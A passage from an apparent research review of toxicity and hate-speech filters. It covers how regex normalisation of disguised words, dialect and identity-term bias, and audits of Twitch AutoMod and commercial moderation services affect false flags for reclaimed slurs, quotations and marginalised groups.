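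Llama 3 missed far fewer disguised attacks than Perspective, but it was no better at handling reclaimed slurs or quotations. Detecting disguised spellings and recognising harmless uses are separate tasks, and pattern matching helps only with the first.

The figures also suggest values for *r*, the share of newly matched harmless texts that a classifier flags after a pattern restores the disguised word. If Perspective treated restored words as it treated the plain ones in HateCheck, *r* would be about 2% for harmless profanity and 72% for reclaimed slurs.

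Results also varied by slur. Perspective wrongly flagged all 19 reclaimed uses of the N-word and all 32 of the F-word and its longer form, but only 4 of 15 uses of the B-word. A BERT classifier wrongly flagged only 2 of the 19 uses of the N-word, but all 32 uses of the F-word and its longer form. A second BERT classifier, trained on different data, flagged all 19 uses of the N-word, so the training data seem to matter a great deal.

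Current models do much better overall. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) ran HateCheck on four Chinese language models in September 2026. The models' balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on hateful and on harmless texts, was between 95% and 97%, compared with about 69% for Perspective in 2020.

The remaining false flags still include the same kinds of text. One of the four models, GLM-5.3-Flash, wrongly flagged 10.4% of harmless texts about Black people, compared with at most 3.6% for any other group. Eight of its 13 errors on texts about Black people were on reclaimed slurs. HateCheck has 19 such texts for the N-word, so the model got about two in five wrong despite its high overall score. The gap between Black people and the other groups was much smaller when Wang and Song compared only sentences that were identical except for the group's name.

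Another model, MiniMax M3.1 Flash, wrongly flagged 27 of the 173 quotations (16%). Its explanations often described the text as a quotation but still treated the quoted words as hateful. The errors were spread evenly across the groups mentioned in the quotations.

The Hy4 Preview model tended to miss attacks disguised by altered spelling when it had also missed the plainly spelled versions. Restoring the spelling wouldn't have helped in these cases, many of which were attacks on women.

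HateCheck can reveal a weakness in a model, but a good score doesn't prove that the model will classify real posts accurately. Röttger and colleagues wrote sentences with clear meanings, and their annotators agreed almost perfectly, whereas the annotators who judged real posts containing slurs agreed far less.

Evidence is also more limited outside English. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) covers ten other languages but leaves out reclaimed slurs and homonyms because most of those languages have no direct equivalents. *SEAHateCheck* (2026), which covers Southeast Asian languages, leaves out both for a similar reason.

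### Masking a word out of courtesy

Writers often alter the spelling of an offensive word out of politeness, but patterns for disguised words are based on the idea that they have something to hide. Nozza and Hovy surveyed 150 research papers from 2021 that contained offensive words. Authors usually masked the English words but rarely masked those in other languages. Masking spares readers, keeps a paper looking professional and avoids spreading the word.

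Authors masked words inconsistently. Some replaced one vowel, others replaced two letters or nearly the whole word, and some masked the same word in two ways within one paper. This inconsistency is a particular problem for people reading in a second language, who may not recognise a masked word and can't easily look it up. Nozza and Hovy recommend replacing only the first vowel, so that "damn" becomes "d*mn".

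Zhuo and colleagues' example regex for "fuck" matches `f*ck`, the form that Nozza and Hovy recommend. Used without a word list, the regex would flag writers who mask the word and miss those who spell it out.

Even if hostile writers disguise words more often than others, most messages with a disguised word may still be harmless. Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 messages are harmful, and that 10% of the harmful messages and 3% of the harmless ones contain a disguised word. Then 100 harmful messages and 270 harmless ones contain one, so 73% of the messages with a disguised word are harmless. None of these studies measured both rates in real traffic, so the true share is unknown, and it would vary from one site to another.

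### Algospeak and the fear of being filtered

People also change words that they expect a filter to penalise. This is called algospeak, and a common example is "unalive" for "kill" or "dead". Some algospeak replaces the names of targeted groups. TikTok users have replaced "lesbian" with "le$bian", which became "le dollar bean", and "LGBTQ" with "leg booty". *Black Content Creators' Responses and Resistance Strategies on TikTok* (2023) describes creators who use emoji, replace words or mouth them silently to avoid having their videos hidden.

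In a 2022 poll, nearly a third of American social media users said they had used emoji or alternative phrases to get round moderation. In an interview study, 19 TikTok creators described the platform's moderation as seemingly random, often inaccurate and biased against marginalised communities. Most suspected that TikTok also scanned speech, so they used altered words when talking too.

Ungless, Markl and Ross (2024), in *Experiences of Censorship on TikTok Across Marginalised Identities*, surveyed 627 people in the United Kingdom who had posted on TikTok. Overall, 12.8% said the platform had removed something they posted, and 14.1% believed it had suppressed their posts by showing them to fewer people. The table shows the answers by ethnic group.

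| Ethnic group | Respondents | Reported removal | Suspected suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 45 | 13.3% | 20.0% |
| Black | 45 | 11.1% | 20.0% |
| Mixed or multiple | 21 | 28.6% | 33.3% |
| White | 511 | 12.3% | 12.5% |

Black and white respondents reported similar rates of removal, but Black respondents more often suspected suppression. Users can usually tell when a platform has removed a post, but they often infer suppression from low view counts, which can have other causes. Every group except white respondents was also small.

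Removal affected 22.2% of bisexual respondents, compared with 11.5% of straight respondents and 4.5% of gay respondents. Disabled people reported more removal and suppression than others, even after Ungless and colleagues accounted for how often respondents posted on controversial topics.

People's fear of filtering didn't closely match their own experience. Nonbinary respondents were more likely than men to believe that TikTok censors posts about social justice, but the two groups didn't differ significantly in how often they reported losing such posts. Trans respondents believed more strongly than others that TikTok censors people who use a slur about themselves. Some of these beliefs probably come from what other users report.

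Part of the fear is well founded. TikTok admitted that its Creator Marketplace had wrongly rejected phrases containing "Black". Ungless and colleagues also cite leaked documents, published by the news site Netzpolitik, showing that TikTok's moderators deliberately suppressed videos featuring disabled people. But the first case involved a rule about word combinations and the second involved human moderators, so neither confirms that a slur pattern caused the losses people reported. Audits of Twitch and of commercial moderation services offer more direct evidence about filters. No study here shows how much of the suspected suppression happened.

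In *We are going to kill “unalive”*, the technologist Anil Dash (2026) argues that many people never check whether a word is really forbidden. Dash also points out that someone who has set up a personal filter to avoid posts about rape will still see posts that say "grape" instead. A pattern that recognised the substitute could hide those posts from that reader without removing them for everyone else, as long as the site let readers choose whether to apply it.

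### What a rewriting step can remove

Normalisation restores the letters of a disguised word but discards any clue to why the writer disguised it. In "My neighbour called me an id\*ot again," the asterisk suggests that the writer is repeating the insult reluctantly. After a program changes "id\*ot" to "idiot", only the rest of the sentence indicates to the classifier that the writer is reporting abuse. If the program also strips symbols, as ToxiCR does, it may delete quotation marks too. HateCheck shows that several classifiers struggled with quotations even when the punctuation was intact.

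Rewriting disguised words can also expose writers to the false flags they were trying to avoid. For example, a writer may change "lesbian" to "le$bian" because a classifier wrongly flags names for groups. A program that converts "$" to "s" restores the original word, which the classifier can then flag.

One of the people Chance and colleagues interviewed distinguished between the N-word ending in "-er" and the form ending in "-a". The interviewee associated the first more strongly with malice and said that Black speakers more commonly reclaim the second. The ending is one of the few clues to intent in the text itself, though it isn't proof, since anyone can type either form.

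A developer who treats "-a" as a disguised version of "-er" removes a clue that the word may be reclaimed. All 19 of HateCheck's reclaimed uses of the N-word end in "-a", including the 17 that one BERT classifier correctly accepted. If a program had rewritten them with "-er", the classifier might have flagged some. Röttger and colleagues didn't test this, but a developer could by running the sentences with each ending through a classifier.

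## How trained classifiers react to group names and dialect

Zhuo and colleagues base their warning about minorities on a single study of trained classifiers, *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019). It found that classifiers wrongly labelled tweets in African American English, a variety of English common among Black Americans, as offensive or abusive at least five times as often as tweets in White-aligned English. The study didn't test patterns for disguised words, but its results matter here because a pattern's effect on bias depends partly on how biased the classifier already is.

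### The study behind the claim

The study used two sets of tweets that paid online workers had labelled. Thomas Davidson and colleagues compiled about 25,000 tweets, starting from 1,000 terms in Hatebase, which workers labelled as hate speech, offensive or neither. The workers labelled 77% of these tweets offensive, probably because the search began with Hatebase terms. Antigoni-Maria Founta and colleagues compiled about 100,000 tweets, which workers labelled hateful, abusive, spam or none of these.

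Twitter accounts don't usually state the owner's race, so Sap and colleagues estimated each tweet's dialect from its words. They used an existing model built from 60 million geotagged tweets and US census data on race. "Dialect" in this study therefore mostly means vocabulary, which is also what word lists and regexes match.

They trained a neural network on each dataset and compared its errors. Each percentage in the table is the share of tweets wrongly given a label.

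| Training data | Wrong label | African American English | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | Offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| Davidson | Hate speech | 0.8% | 3.8% |
| Davidson | Neither | 1.1% | 7.9% |
| Founta | Abusive | 26.0% | 4.5% |
| Founta | Hateful | 1.7% | 0.8% |
| Founta | None of these | 4.2% | 30.5% |

The large gaps in false flags are in the labels for rude language. The Davidson classifier wrongly applied the hate speech label more often to White-aligned tweets, and the Founta classifier's false-flag rates for "hateful" were below 2% for both groups. A site that removed only hate speech would see a much smaller gap, in percentage points, than one that removed all rude tweets. Some of the 46.3% may also be hateful tweets that the classifier labeled offensive, which also counts as an error.

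The classifiers also made the opposite error more often in White-aligned English, letting through tweets that workers had labelled as abuse (or, in the Founta data, as spam).

Sap and colleagues then ran the classifiers on unlabelled tweets. The Davidson classifier gave tweets in African American English an average 38.7% probability of being offensive, compared with 18.5% for White-aligned tweets. In a second collection, from people who had stated their race in a survey, the averages were 20.0% for Black authors and 13.5% for White authors. The gap between authors is smaller than the gap between dialects, presumably because many African Americans don't write in the dialect all the time.

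The researchers assumed that the average tweet is equally toxic in both dialects but didn't check the tweets, so these averages are not error rates. They also tested Perspective API, whose scores rose with the use of African American English in both labelled datasets (correlations of 0.31 and 0.45). In the two collections of ordinary tweets, the correlations with dialect or race were in the same direction but very weak (0.06 and 0.04).

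Part of the bias came from the people who labelled the training data. In an experiment with 1,351 tweets, Sap and colleagues gave some workers only the text, told others the tweet's likely dialect, and told a third group the author's likely race. The table shows how often workers answered "yes" for tweets in African American English.

| Information given | "Offensive to you" | "Could offend anyone" |
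|---|---|---|
| Text only | 26.9% | 42.5% |
| Likely dialect | 23.2% | 33.1% |
| Author's likely race | 18.0% | 30.1% |

All the reductions were statistically significant except the effect of dialect on whether workers themselves took offence. However, both better-informed groups also read in their instructions that certain words, including the N-word ending in "-a", are considered harmless when Black people use them, so some workers may simply have followed that hint. About three quarters of the workers were White, and some may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced.

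### How a group name becomes a sign of abuse

Classifiers can also treat ordinary names for groups as signs of toxicity, in any dialect. In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) at Jigsaw, the company behind Perspective, traced this to the training data. They studied a classifier trained on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Early versions gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man".

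The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. In a test set drawn from the same source, 9.6% of comments were toxic. If the training data had the same share, we can estimate how many of the comments containing "gay" were toxic:

3% × 9.6% ÷ 0.5% ≈ 58%

The table repeats this for other terms. The published frequencies are rounded, so the estimates in the last column are rough.

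| Term | Share of toxic comments with the term | Share of all comments with the term | Estimated share of the term's comments that are toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.5% | 58% |
| queer | 0.3% | 0.06% | 48% |
| homosexual | 0.8% | 0.2% | 38% |
| muslim | 0.2% | 0.1% | 19% |
| black | 0.7% | 0.6% | 11% |
| atheist | 0.09% | 0.1% | 9% |

Training adjusts a classifier to predict the labels as accurately as it can. On this data, labeling every comment that contains "gay" as toxic would be right more often than wrong. The classifier could learn to use the surrounding words instead, but it would need enough harmless comments containing "gay" to correct the simpler rule, and there were few. "Atheist" doesn't cause this problem because it is about as common in toxic comments as in the rest.

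People who attack a group tend to name it, so the name becomes associated with abuse in any collection of real comments where most discussion of the group comes from its attackers. This can happen without anyone intending it or mislabeling a comment.

A classifier may also score the same sentence differently depending on which group it names. Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, tested toxic-bert, a widely used public model, on "That Christian guy is pointing a gun at that lady." The sentence scored 0.68, and replacing "Christian" with "Muslim" raised the score to 0.90. A site with a cut-off of 0.7 would flag only the second version.

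### Measuring bias across all cut-offs

A false positive rate depends on the cut-off, so researchers also use measures that don't require one. The usual choice is AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 1 means every toxic comment scores higher than every harmless one, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

Calculating the AUC separately for each group can miss serious bias. Dixon and colleagues invented an example in which a classifier scores comments about "tall", "average" and "short" people. Its AUC is 0.93 for each group. But it gives all comments about short people much higher scores, so the AUC falls to 0.79 when the three groups are combined.

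Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, address this by comparing comments that mention a group with the rest, which they call the background. They define three measures:

- **Subgroup AUC** compares toxic and harmless comments that both mention the group. A low value means the classifier can't tell them apart.
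- **BPSN AUC** ("background positive, subgroup negative") compares toxic background comments with harmless comments that mention the group. A low value means that harmless comments about the group often outrank real abuse, so they are likely to become false positives.
- **BNSP AUC** ("background negative, subgroup positive") compares harmless background comments with toxic comments that mention the group. A low value means the classifier is likely to miss attacks on the group.

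Here is a small invented example with two comments of each kind.

| | Harmless scores | Toxic scores |
|---|---|---|
| Background | 0.10, 0.20 | 0.60, 0.80 |
| Mentions the group | 0.50, 0.70 | 0.85, 0.90 |

Both toxic comments about the group score higher than both harmless ones, so the subgroup AUC is 1. They also score higher than the harmless background comments, so the BNSP AUC is 1. The BPSN AUC compares the toxic background comments, which scored 0.60 and 0.80, with the harmless comments about the group, which scored 0.50 and 0.70. The toxic comment scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the BPSN AUC is 0.75. The operator can't fix this by moving the cut-off. A cut-off of 0.55 wrongly flags the harmless comment that scored 0.70, and a cut-off of 0.75 misses the toxic comment that scored 0.60.

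Suppose the developer adds a slur pattern that raises a comment's score by 0.20. It matches the harmless comment at 0.50 because the writer is quoting an insult, so that comment now scores 0.70. The BPSN AUC falls to 0.5, but the subgroup AUC stays at 1. The developer would notice the drop by comparing the BPSN AUC with and without the pattern.

Borkan and colleagues applied the measures to two versions of Perspective's toxicity classifier, using 77,000 simple sentences generated from templates. Jigsaw had added harmless training examples before releasing the later version.

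| Term | BPSN AUC, first version | BPSN AUC, sixth version |
|---|---|---|
| homosexual | 0.43 | 0.91 |
| gay | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| lesbian | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| transgender | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| straight | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The first version scored a harmless sentence containing "homosexual" as more toxic than a toxic sentence without the word more than half the time. When both sentences contained the word, it scored the toxic one higher 98% of the time (a subgroup AUC of 0.98), so a test limited to such sentences would have shown almost no problem.

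They also tested both versions on real comments that people had labelled for toxicity and for the groups mentioned. About 28% of the comments that mentioned gay or lesbian people were toxic, compared with 8% of all comments. The bias was larger and more varied on these real comments than on the template sentences. The groups most affected included Black, gay and Jewish people, whom online commenters often attack. The later version improved on short comments, but the improvement was much smaller when longer comments were included.

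These measures detect a shift in scores only if it changes how toxic and harmless comments rank against each other. In the template test, the first version scored harmless sentences with "black" higher than other harmless sentences, but few of them scored above toxic ones, so its BPSN AUC was 0.99. A site with a strict cut-off could still flag these harmless sentences, so developers also need false positive rates at the cut-off they use.

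### Are the words or the grammar to blame?

A regex for slurs or swearing responds to words, not grammar. If classifiers flag African American English because of particular words, a regex for the same words could have the same bias, but if grammar were the cause, the classifiers' bias would be little evidence about regexes.

Harris, Halevy and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, tried to separate the effects of grammar and word choice. They trained two BERT classifiers, one on the Davidson data and one on part of the Founta data, and applied them to 50,000 tweets very likely to be in African American English. They then replaced swear words with milder words of similar meaning, which produced about 6,000 usable rewrites. The share of tweets classified as hateful, abusive or offensive fell by roughly 20% to 30%.

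To test grammar, the researchers listed words and phrases, such as particular auxiliary verbs, that are typical of four kinds of construction. The classifiers' decisions followed similar patterns whichever kind a tweet contained. Word choice therefore seems to matter more than these four aspects of grammar, though much of the flagging remained without the swearing.

Swearing does make a tweet more likely to be flagged, but how much more likely is uncertain. Bose, Pandey and Fund, in *[Re] Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, repeated this part of the study and also found that tweets without swear words were flagged less often. But the result depended heavily on the choice of replacement words, and they couldn't recreate the original list exactly.

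It is also unclear how many of the flags were errors. The definition of "offensive" in the Davidson data covers any tweet with profanity, even a friendly one. A classifier that flags a friendly swear word is therefore reproducing its training labels, much as ToxiCR does with code reviews.

Some profane words are part of a dialect. Speakers of African American English, for instance, may use "his ass" to mean simply "him". Sap and colleagues report that Perspective rated "I saw him yesterday" 6% toxic and "I saw his ass yesterday" 95%. A profanity pattern that included "ass" would also match the second sentence, even if it matched only whole words.

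Individual words don't fully explain the bias, however. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019) compared tweets that contained the same keyword and found that the bias tended to persist. One classifier was 2.7 times as likely to predict hate speech for tweets with the B-word if they were in language associated with Black users, but slightly less likely to predict it for such tweets when the keyword was the N-word ending in "-a". The rest of each tweet could still differ, including any other swear words, so the comparison doesn't prove that grammar was responsible.

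To check whether any single word explained their results, Sap and colleagues left out all tweets with that word and recalculated the correlation between dialect and each label. For nearly every word, the correlation barely changed. The exception was the "hateful" label in the Founta data, whose correlation with African American English fell from 0.14 to 0.05 without tweets containing the "-a" form of the N-word. The singular and plural of that form were also the strongest predictors of the label in a simple word-based model. Most of the association between dialect and the hate speech label in that dataset therefore came from one slur that Black speakers have commonly reclaimed. This is the closest the study comes to supporting the claim about slur patterns, because a pattern can match a specific word.

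Harris and colleagues report that Zhou and others found that correcting the training data reduces bias against African American English more than common debiasing techniques do, so debiasing the finished classifier may not be enough.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Ghimire compared toxic-bert's scores for tweets in African American English and Standard American English, using 10,000 tweets for each. The average toxicity score was 0.28 for African American English and 0.15 for Standard American English. For "identity hate", the averages were 0.046 and 0.005. The median toxicity score for the African American English tweets was about 0.05, so most scored low and a minority with very high scores raised the average. That would fit a model that reacts to particular words, but the study didn't test this.

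The evidence is fairly weak. It covers one model, whose documentation recommends a successor. Another model assigned the dialect labels, and Ghimire counted all the tweets as harmless without having anyone read them. If one group's tweets contained more real insults, part of the gap would reflect those insults rather than bias.

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) describes a program that searches for surface features that a classifier relies on too heavily. A language model reads sample comments and proposes features as short pieces of code, such as a test for any word on a list of religions. These are pattern features, but the program uses them to study a classifier. It keeps the features that are reliably linked to a label. GPT-4o then rewrites comments to remove each feature, and the program records how much the classifier's estimate changes.

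The program selected ten features when applied to CivilComments, a dataset of public comments labelled for toxicity. The table shows how far a BERT-based classifier's estimated probability of toxicity fell when GPT-4o removed each feature.

| Feature | Contains identity terms | Fall in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Derogatory terms such as "idiot" | No | 66.8 |
| Names of ethnic, religious or racial groups | Yes | 52.1 |
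| Terms related to racism or supremacy | Yes | 49.5 |
| Sexual orientation terms | Yes | 49.4 |
| Racial or ethnic identifiers | Yes | 48.5 |
| Social issues such as racism and sexism | No | 48.3 |
| Mentions of race or ethnicity | Yes | 46.3 |
| Religious keywords | Yes | 43.0 |
| Frequent use of "you" | No | 39.7 |
| Interjections | No | 24.3 |

The results for a RoBERTa classifier were similar. These figures are upper limits, because GPT-4o usually removed all the features in a comment at once. If a comment contained both "idiot" and "Muslim", the whole fall counted towards both. The results for group names are more worrying than those for "idiot", which is debatable as a misleading feature because an insult is often good evidence that a comment is toxic.

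The BERT classifier was right about 93% of the time on average, but only 59% of the time in the worst of 16 categories, each pairing one of eight identities with one of the two labels. The newer RoBERTa did slightly worse, at 56% in its worst category. Both models are old, but the comparison suggests that a stronger language model doesn't remove an association present in the data. Retraining only the last layer on more balanced examples raised both worst-category figures to about 72%.

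Reducing this bias can also make a classifier miss more toxic comments. Ravuru and Srivastava compared their features with a simple list of words typical of toxic comments. With one retraining method, their features made the classifier more accurate on harmless comments than the word list did, but less accurate on toxic ones, for all eight identities.

*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) directly compares a word list with trained models. Two of the three authors work for Tuteliq, a company that builds safety systems. The paper uses HateCheck to compare harmless sentences that resemble hate, such as counterspeech and reclaimed slurs, with hateful sentences that contain no slurs or swearing. The table shows the English results.

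| System | Harmless sentences flagged | Hateful sentences missed |
|---|---|---|
| Word list | 52.7% | 60.7% |
| Toxicity classifier | 51.8% | 42.1% |
| Qwen3Guard, small | 41.3% | 15.0% |
| Qwen3Guard, large | 26.2% | 8.6% |
| PolyGuard | 60.7% | 0.7% |

The word list flagged a larger share of the harmless sentences than of the hateful ones. Many of its correct matches came from identity terms such as "gay" and "black", which also caused its false flags. Without those terms, it would therefore have caught even fewer hateful sentences. The list had no patterns for disguised spellings, and the hateful sentences were of a kind that any word list would handle badly.

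The toxicity classifier flagged harmless sentences about as often as the list did, so a trained model isn't automatically fairer to these texts. The other three models were much better at finding hate, but only the large Qwen3Guard wrongly flagged far fewer sentences than the list. Developers built these three models to judge requests to chatbots, and Sabadin and colleagues acknowledge testing them outside that purpose.

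The word list's errors also depended on how well it covered a language. In Hindi written in Latin letters, it flagged none of the sentences, harmless or hateful. Judged only by false positives, it would seem to treat Hindi speakers best.

### What a pattern might add to a biased classifier

None of these studies added or removed a classifier's pattern for disguised words, but their results suggest that some effects of doing so are more likely than others.

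Restoring a disguised group name may carry a considerable risk of a false flag. When Ravuru and Srivastava removed identity terms and any other listed features, the estimated probability of toxicity fell by more than 40 points. Restoring a name could raise it by part of that amount.

Error rates from Sap and colleagues show that the effect of a pattern that blocks text outright depends heavily on which classifier label it is added to. To amplify bias under the condition given earlier, a pattern added to the Davidson classifier's "offensive" label would have to match harmless tweets that the classifier hasn't already flagged more than 8.7 times as often in African American English as in White-aligned English. A profanity pattern probably wouldn't reach that threshold, so the ratio between the two groups' false-flag rates would fall even though both groups would receive more false flags.

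For the Founta classifier's "hateful" label, the pattern would need to match only about 2.1 times as often. A pattern for the N-word that also accepts the "-a" ending could plausibly exceed that ratio, because that form is closely tied to the dialect. But the classifier probably already flags most tweets that spell the word plainly, so the pattern's added effect would come mainly from disguised spellings in harmless tweets. None of these studies counted such spellings.

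Real profanity patterns may also match harmless texts less evenly across groups than the invented pattern used earlier, which matched 1% in each group. Harris and colleagues believe that swear words are more common in African American English than in other English dialects. If they are right, a real pattern would match harmless tweets by speakers of that dialect more often. It is unknown whether this also holds for disguised swear words. Writers of the dialect also use spellings such as "dat" for "that", which a detector could mistake for disguises.

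Researchers could measure much of this by testing a classifier with and without a disguise pattern on the public collection of tweets used by Harris and colleagues and by Ghimire. People who know the dialect would need to judge every tweet that only the pattern flagged.

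## What tests of deployed filters found

Companies rarely publish how their filters work, so researchers test them from outside by sending in texts and recording which ones get through. These tests show how deployed filters treat slurs, disguised words and harmless texts about targeted groups. They can't isolate the effect of a single pattern, because outsiders can't switch it off.

### Twitch's AutoMod

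*Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* audited AutoMod, Twitch's live chat filter. (Discord's word-list tool, also called AutoMod, is a different product.) Twitch says AutoMod uses machine learning. Streamers set its strictness from 0 to 4, with separate filters for misogyny and for hatred based on disability; sexuality and gender; and race, ethnicity and religion.

From December 2024 to January 2025, the researchers sent about 300,000 messages to channels that nobody else could see. One program posted the messages and another recorded those that appeared in the chat. A third recorded the messages that AutoMod held back, along with the phrase that triggered each decision. Twitch repeatedly banned their accounts, so the researchers created about 30.

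The main test used texts from four datasets, with all four filters at the strictest setting. The last column is calculated from the share of harmless texts that got through.

| Dataset | Kind of text | Hateful texts caught | Harmless texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| SBIC | Social media posts | 19% | 9% |
| DynaHate | Sentences people wrote to fool classifiers | 41% | 41% |
| ToxiGen | Machine-written statements about minority groups | 7% | 2% |
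| Implicit Hate Corpus | Tweets, the hateful ones mostly indirect | 6% | 3% |
| All four | | 22% | 16% |

On DynaHate, AutoMod flagged harmless sentences as often as hateful ones, so a flag didn't indicate whether a sentence was hateful. DynaHate was designed to be unusually hard. The 9% for SBIC may be too high, because the researchers counted a post as hateful only if every annotator had found it offensive. Some of the "harmless" posts that AutoMod flagged had therefore offended most of their annotators.

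Making the filters stricter hardly helped. On the Implicit Hate Corpus, recall rose from 5.3% at the lowest active setting to 6.4% at the highest. AutoMod also ignored the rest of the conversation. It blocked the same 35 of 100 hateful posts whether or not the researchers mixed in 100 harmless ones.

A language model found no swear words in about 90% of the hateful texts that Twitch's AutoMod missed. This figure partly reflects the choice of data, since almost none of ToxiGen's statements contain swear words. A second experiment gives better evidence that AutoMod depends on slurs. The researchers took 110 hateful SBIC posts that AutoMod had missed, all without slurs, and replaced the name of the group with a slur for the same group. AutoMod then blocked all 110.

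Twitch therefore blocked hateful posts that contained a slur but let through equally hostile posts without one. The experiment used only hateful posts, so it doesn't show how often Twitch blocks a harmless message that contains a slur.

### Harmless phrases that AutoMod flagged

Twitch's rules allow some sensitive words when people use them "in an empowering way or as terms of endearment". To test whether AutoMod applies this exception, the researchers picked 20 sensitive phrases from SBIC that they didn't class as slurs. They asked GPT-4o to write ten sentences for each phrase, using it in an empowering, educational or neutral way. One began "All LGBTQ people should live freely". AutoMod flagged 89.5% of the sentences at its middle setting and 98.5% at its strictest.

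These rates don't mean that AutoMod blocks nine in ten harmless messages about minorities. The researchers chose the phrases by hand, and ten sentences built around one phrase are not ten independent tests. If AutoMod reacted to 18 of the 20 phrases regardless of the other words, it would flag 90% of the sentences. GPT-4o also tends to write slogans that few people would type in a live chat, and the group concerned may not consider its "empowering" sentences empowering.

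On ToxiGen, by contrast, AutoMod flagged only 2% of about 20,000 harmless statements, which were also about minority groups. These were easy cases, because the researchers had kept only statements that another classifier rated as very unlikely to be toxic. Still, AutoMod clearly doesn't flag every mention of a group. It flags particular phrases, so how often it flags harmless messages in real chat depends on how often people use those phrases.

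Neither result compares groups, so neither measures bias amplification.

### Disguised terms

The researchers also took 50 sensitive terms from SBIC and had GPT-4o disguise each one in six ways. AutoMod caught all 50 when they were spelled normally. The examples below use mild words in place of the actual terms.

| Change | Example | Terms caught |
|---|---|---|
| None | idiot | 100% |
| Spelling that keeps the sound | idiott | 42% |
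| Added spaces | idi ot | 22% |
| Added punctuation | i.diot | 20% |
| Two or more methods together | i.di ot | 14% |
| Letters masked with asterisks | i***t | 4% |
| Letters reversed | toidi | 0% |

The paper's text gives 4% as the lowest result, but its table lists 0% for reversed letters. The difference hardly matters because few readers would recognise a reversed word in a fast-moving chat.

AutoMod caught some terms far more reliably than others. It caught certain common terms, including the N-word, in every disguised form except reversed spelling. At most two of the 50 terms can have been covered this well, because AutoMod caught only two when asterisks masked the letters. A single extra space got most of the others past the filter.

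The audit can't show why. Twitch may have written patterns for a few words, or its training data may contain many disguised examples of them. Either way, this mainly benefited the people those words insult. AutoMod may also wrongly flag more of these people's messages if it treats friendly spellings of the N-word as disguises, but the researchers didn't test this.

The weakness with asterisks has one advantage. Writers who mask an offensive word out of courtesy will usually get their message through.

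### A hidden blocklist

Some messages appeared neither in the chat nor in the list of messages that AutoMod had held back. Most of these missing messages contained specific slurs, and two forms of the N-word appeared in them close to 800 times. The researchers concluded that Twitch probably removes such messages before they reach AutoMod. The removals continued when the researchers set AutoMod to zero, so streamers apparently can't turn them off.

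The next table shows how much each AutoMod filter caught when it was the only one switched on, and how much of this was due to the hidden stage. The last column is probably a share of the examples caught, not of all examples as the paper describes it, because two of its figures are higher than the total recall.

| Type of hatred | Recall | Due to the hidden stage |
|---|---|---|
| Disability | 10.6% | 6.1% |
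| Misogyny | 19.0% | 1.5% |
| Race, ethnicity and religion | 12.3% | 22.0% |
| Sex, sexuality and gender | 17.5% | 54.8% |

The paper names race, ethnicity and religion as the worst-protected category, but its own results put disability lower.

Hidden word matching can make a classifier look better at protecting one group than another. With the filter for race, ethnicity and religion switched off, word matching accounted for 37.4% of the anti-Black hate that Twitch still caught, but only 8.6% of the anti-Muslim hate and 6.1% of the antisemitic hate. An auditor who looked only at recall might conclude that AutoMod's classifier is better at recognizing anti-Black hate, when many of those detections came from a short list of words.

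The hidden stage also limits a community's control over which language it allows. If one of the two blocked forms is the "-a" ending, Black streamers can't allow friendly uses of it by changing their AutoMod settings. The audit didn't measure how many harmless messages this stage blocked.

All of these results come from English text and from one period. The researchers reported the results to Twitch before publication, and Twitch may have changed its filters since. Language models given Twitch's guidelines did better on a sample of the same texts, so better detection was possible with the technology of the time.

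### Five commercial services

Between March and August 2024, Hartmann and colleagues sent more than five million queries to moderation services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Jigsaw. The texts came from SBIC, ToxiGen, Civil Comments (public comments) and HateXplain (short posts). In each cell below, the first number is the share of harmless texts that the service flagged, and the second is the share of hateful texts that it missed.

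| Service | Civil Comments | HateXplain | SBIC | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 8% / 8% | 44% / 20% | 13% / 25% | 7% / 52% |
| Google | 58% / 2% | 77% / 4% | 50% / 22% | 39% / 36% |
| Microsoft | 20% / 28% | 61% / 10% | 32% / 42% | 16% / 64% |
| OpenAI | 17% / 26% | 41% / 9% | 9% / 53% | 6% / 33% |
| Perspective | 3% / 21% | 42% / 21% | 22% / 55% | 1% / 75% |

One figure looks wrong. OpenAI's reported accuracy on ToxiGen was 70.3%, which implies that it missed about 54% of the hateful texts, not 33%.

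The filters wrongly flagged harmless text most often on HateXplain, where the hatred is mostly explicit, and missed attacks most often on SBIC and ToxiGen, where much of it is implicit. The choice of cut-off explains some of these errors. Perspective missed three quarters of ToxiGen's hateful statements, but its AUC was 0.83, so it usually scored them higher than the harmless ones. A lower cut-off would have caught many more.

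A different cut-off can't correct a service that ranks texts badly. ToxiGen included 200 hateful and 200 harmless statements about Jewish people, and Google's service flagged 385 of the 400. At least 185 of the harmless statements must therefore have been among them, a false positive rate of 92.5% or more. On HateXplain, Google's AUC was 0.31 for texts about Jewish people and 0.42 for texts about Muslims, which is worse than guessing. (Hartmann and colleagues calculated these AUCs on samples in which half the texts concerned the group and half came from the dataset as a whole.)

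The group that fared worst depended on the dataset. On Civil Comments, four of the five services had their two lowest AUCs for texts about Black and LGBTQIA+ people. On HateXplain, three services did best on texts about LGBTQIA+ people. A ranking of groups from one dataset is therefore weak evidence of how a service will treat them elsewhere.

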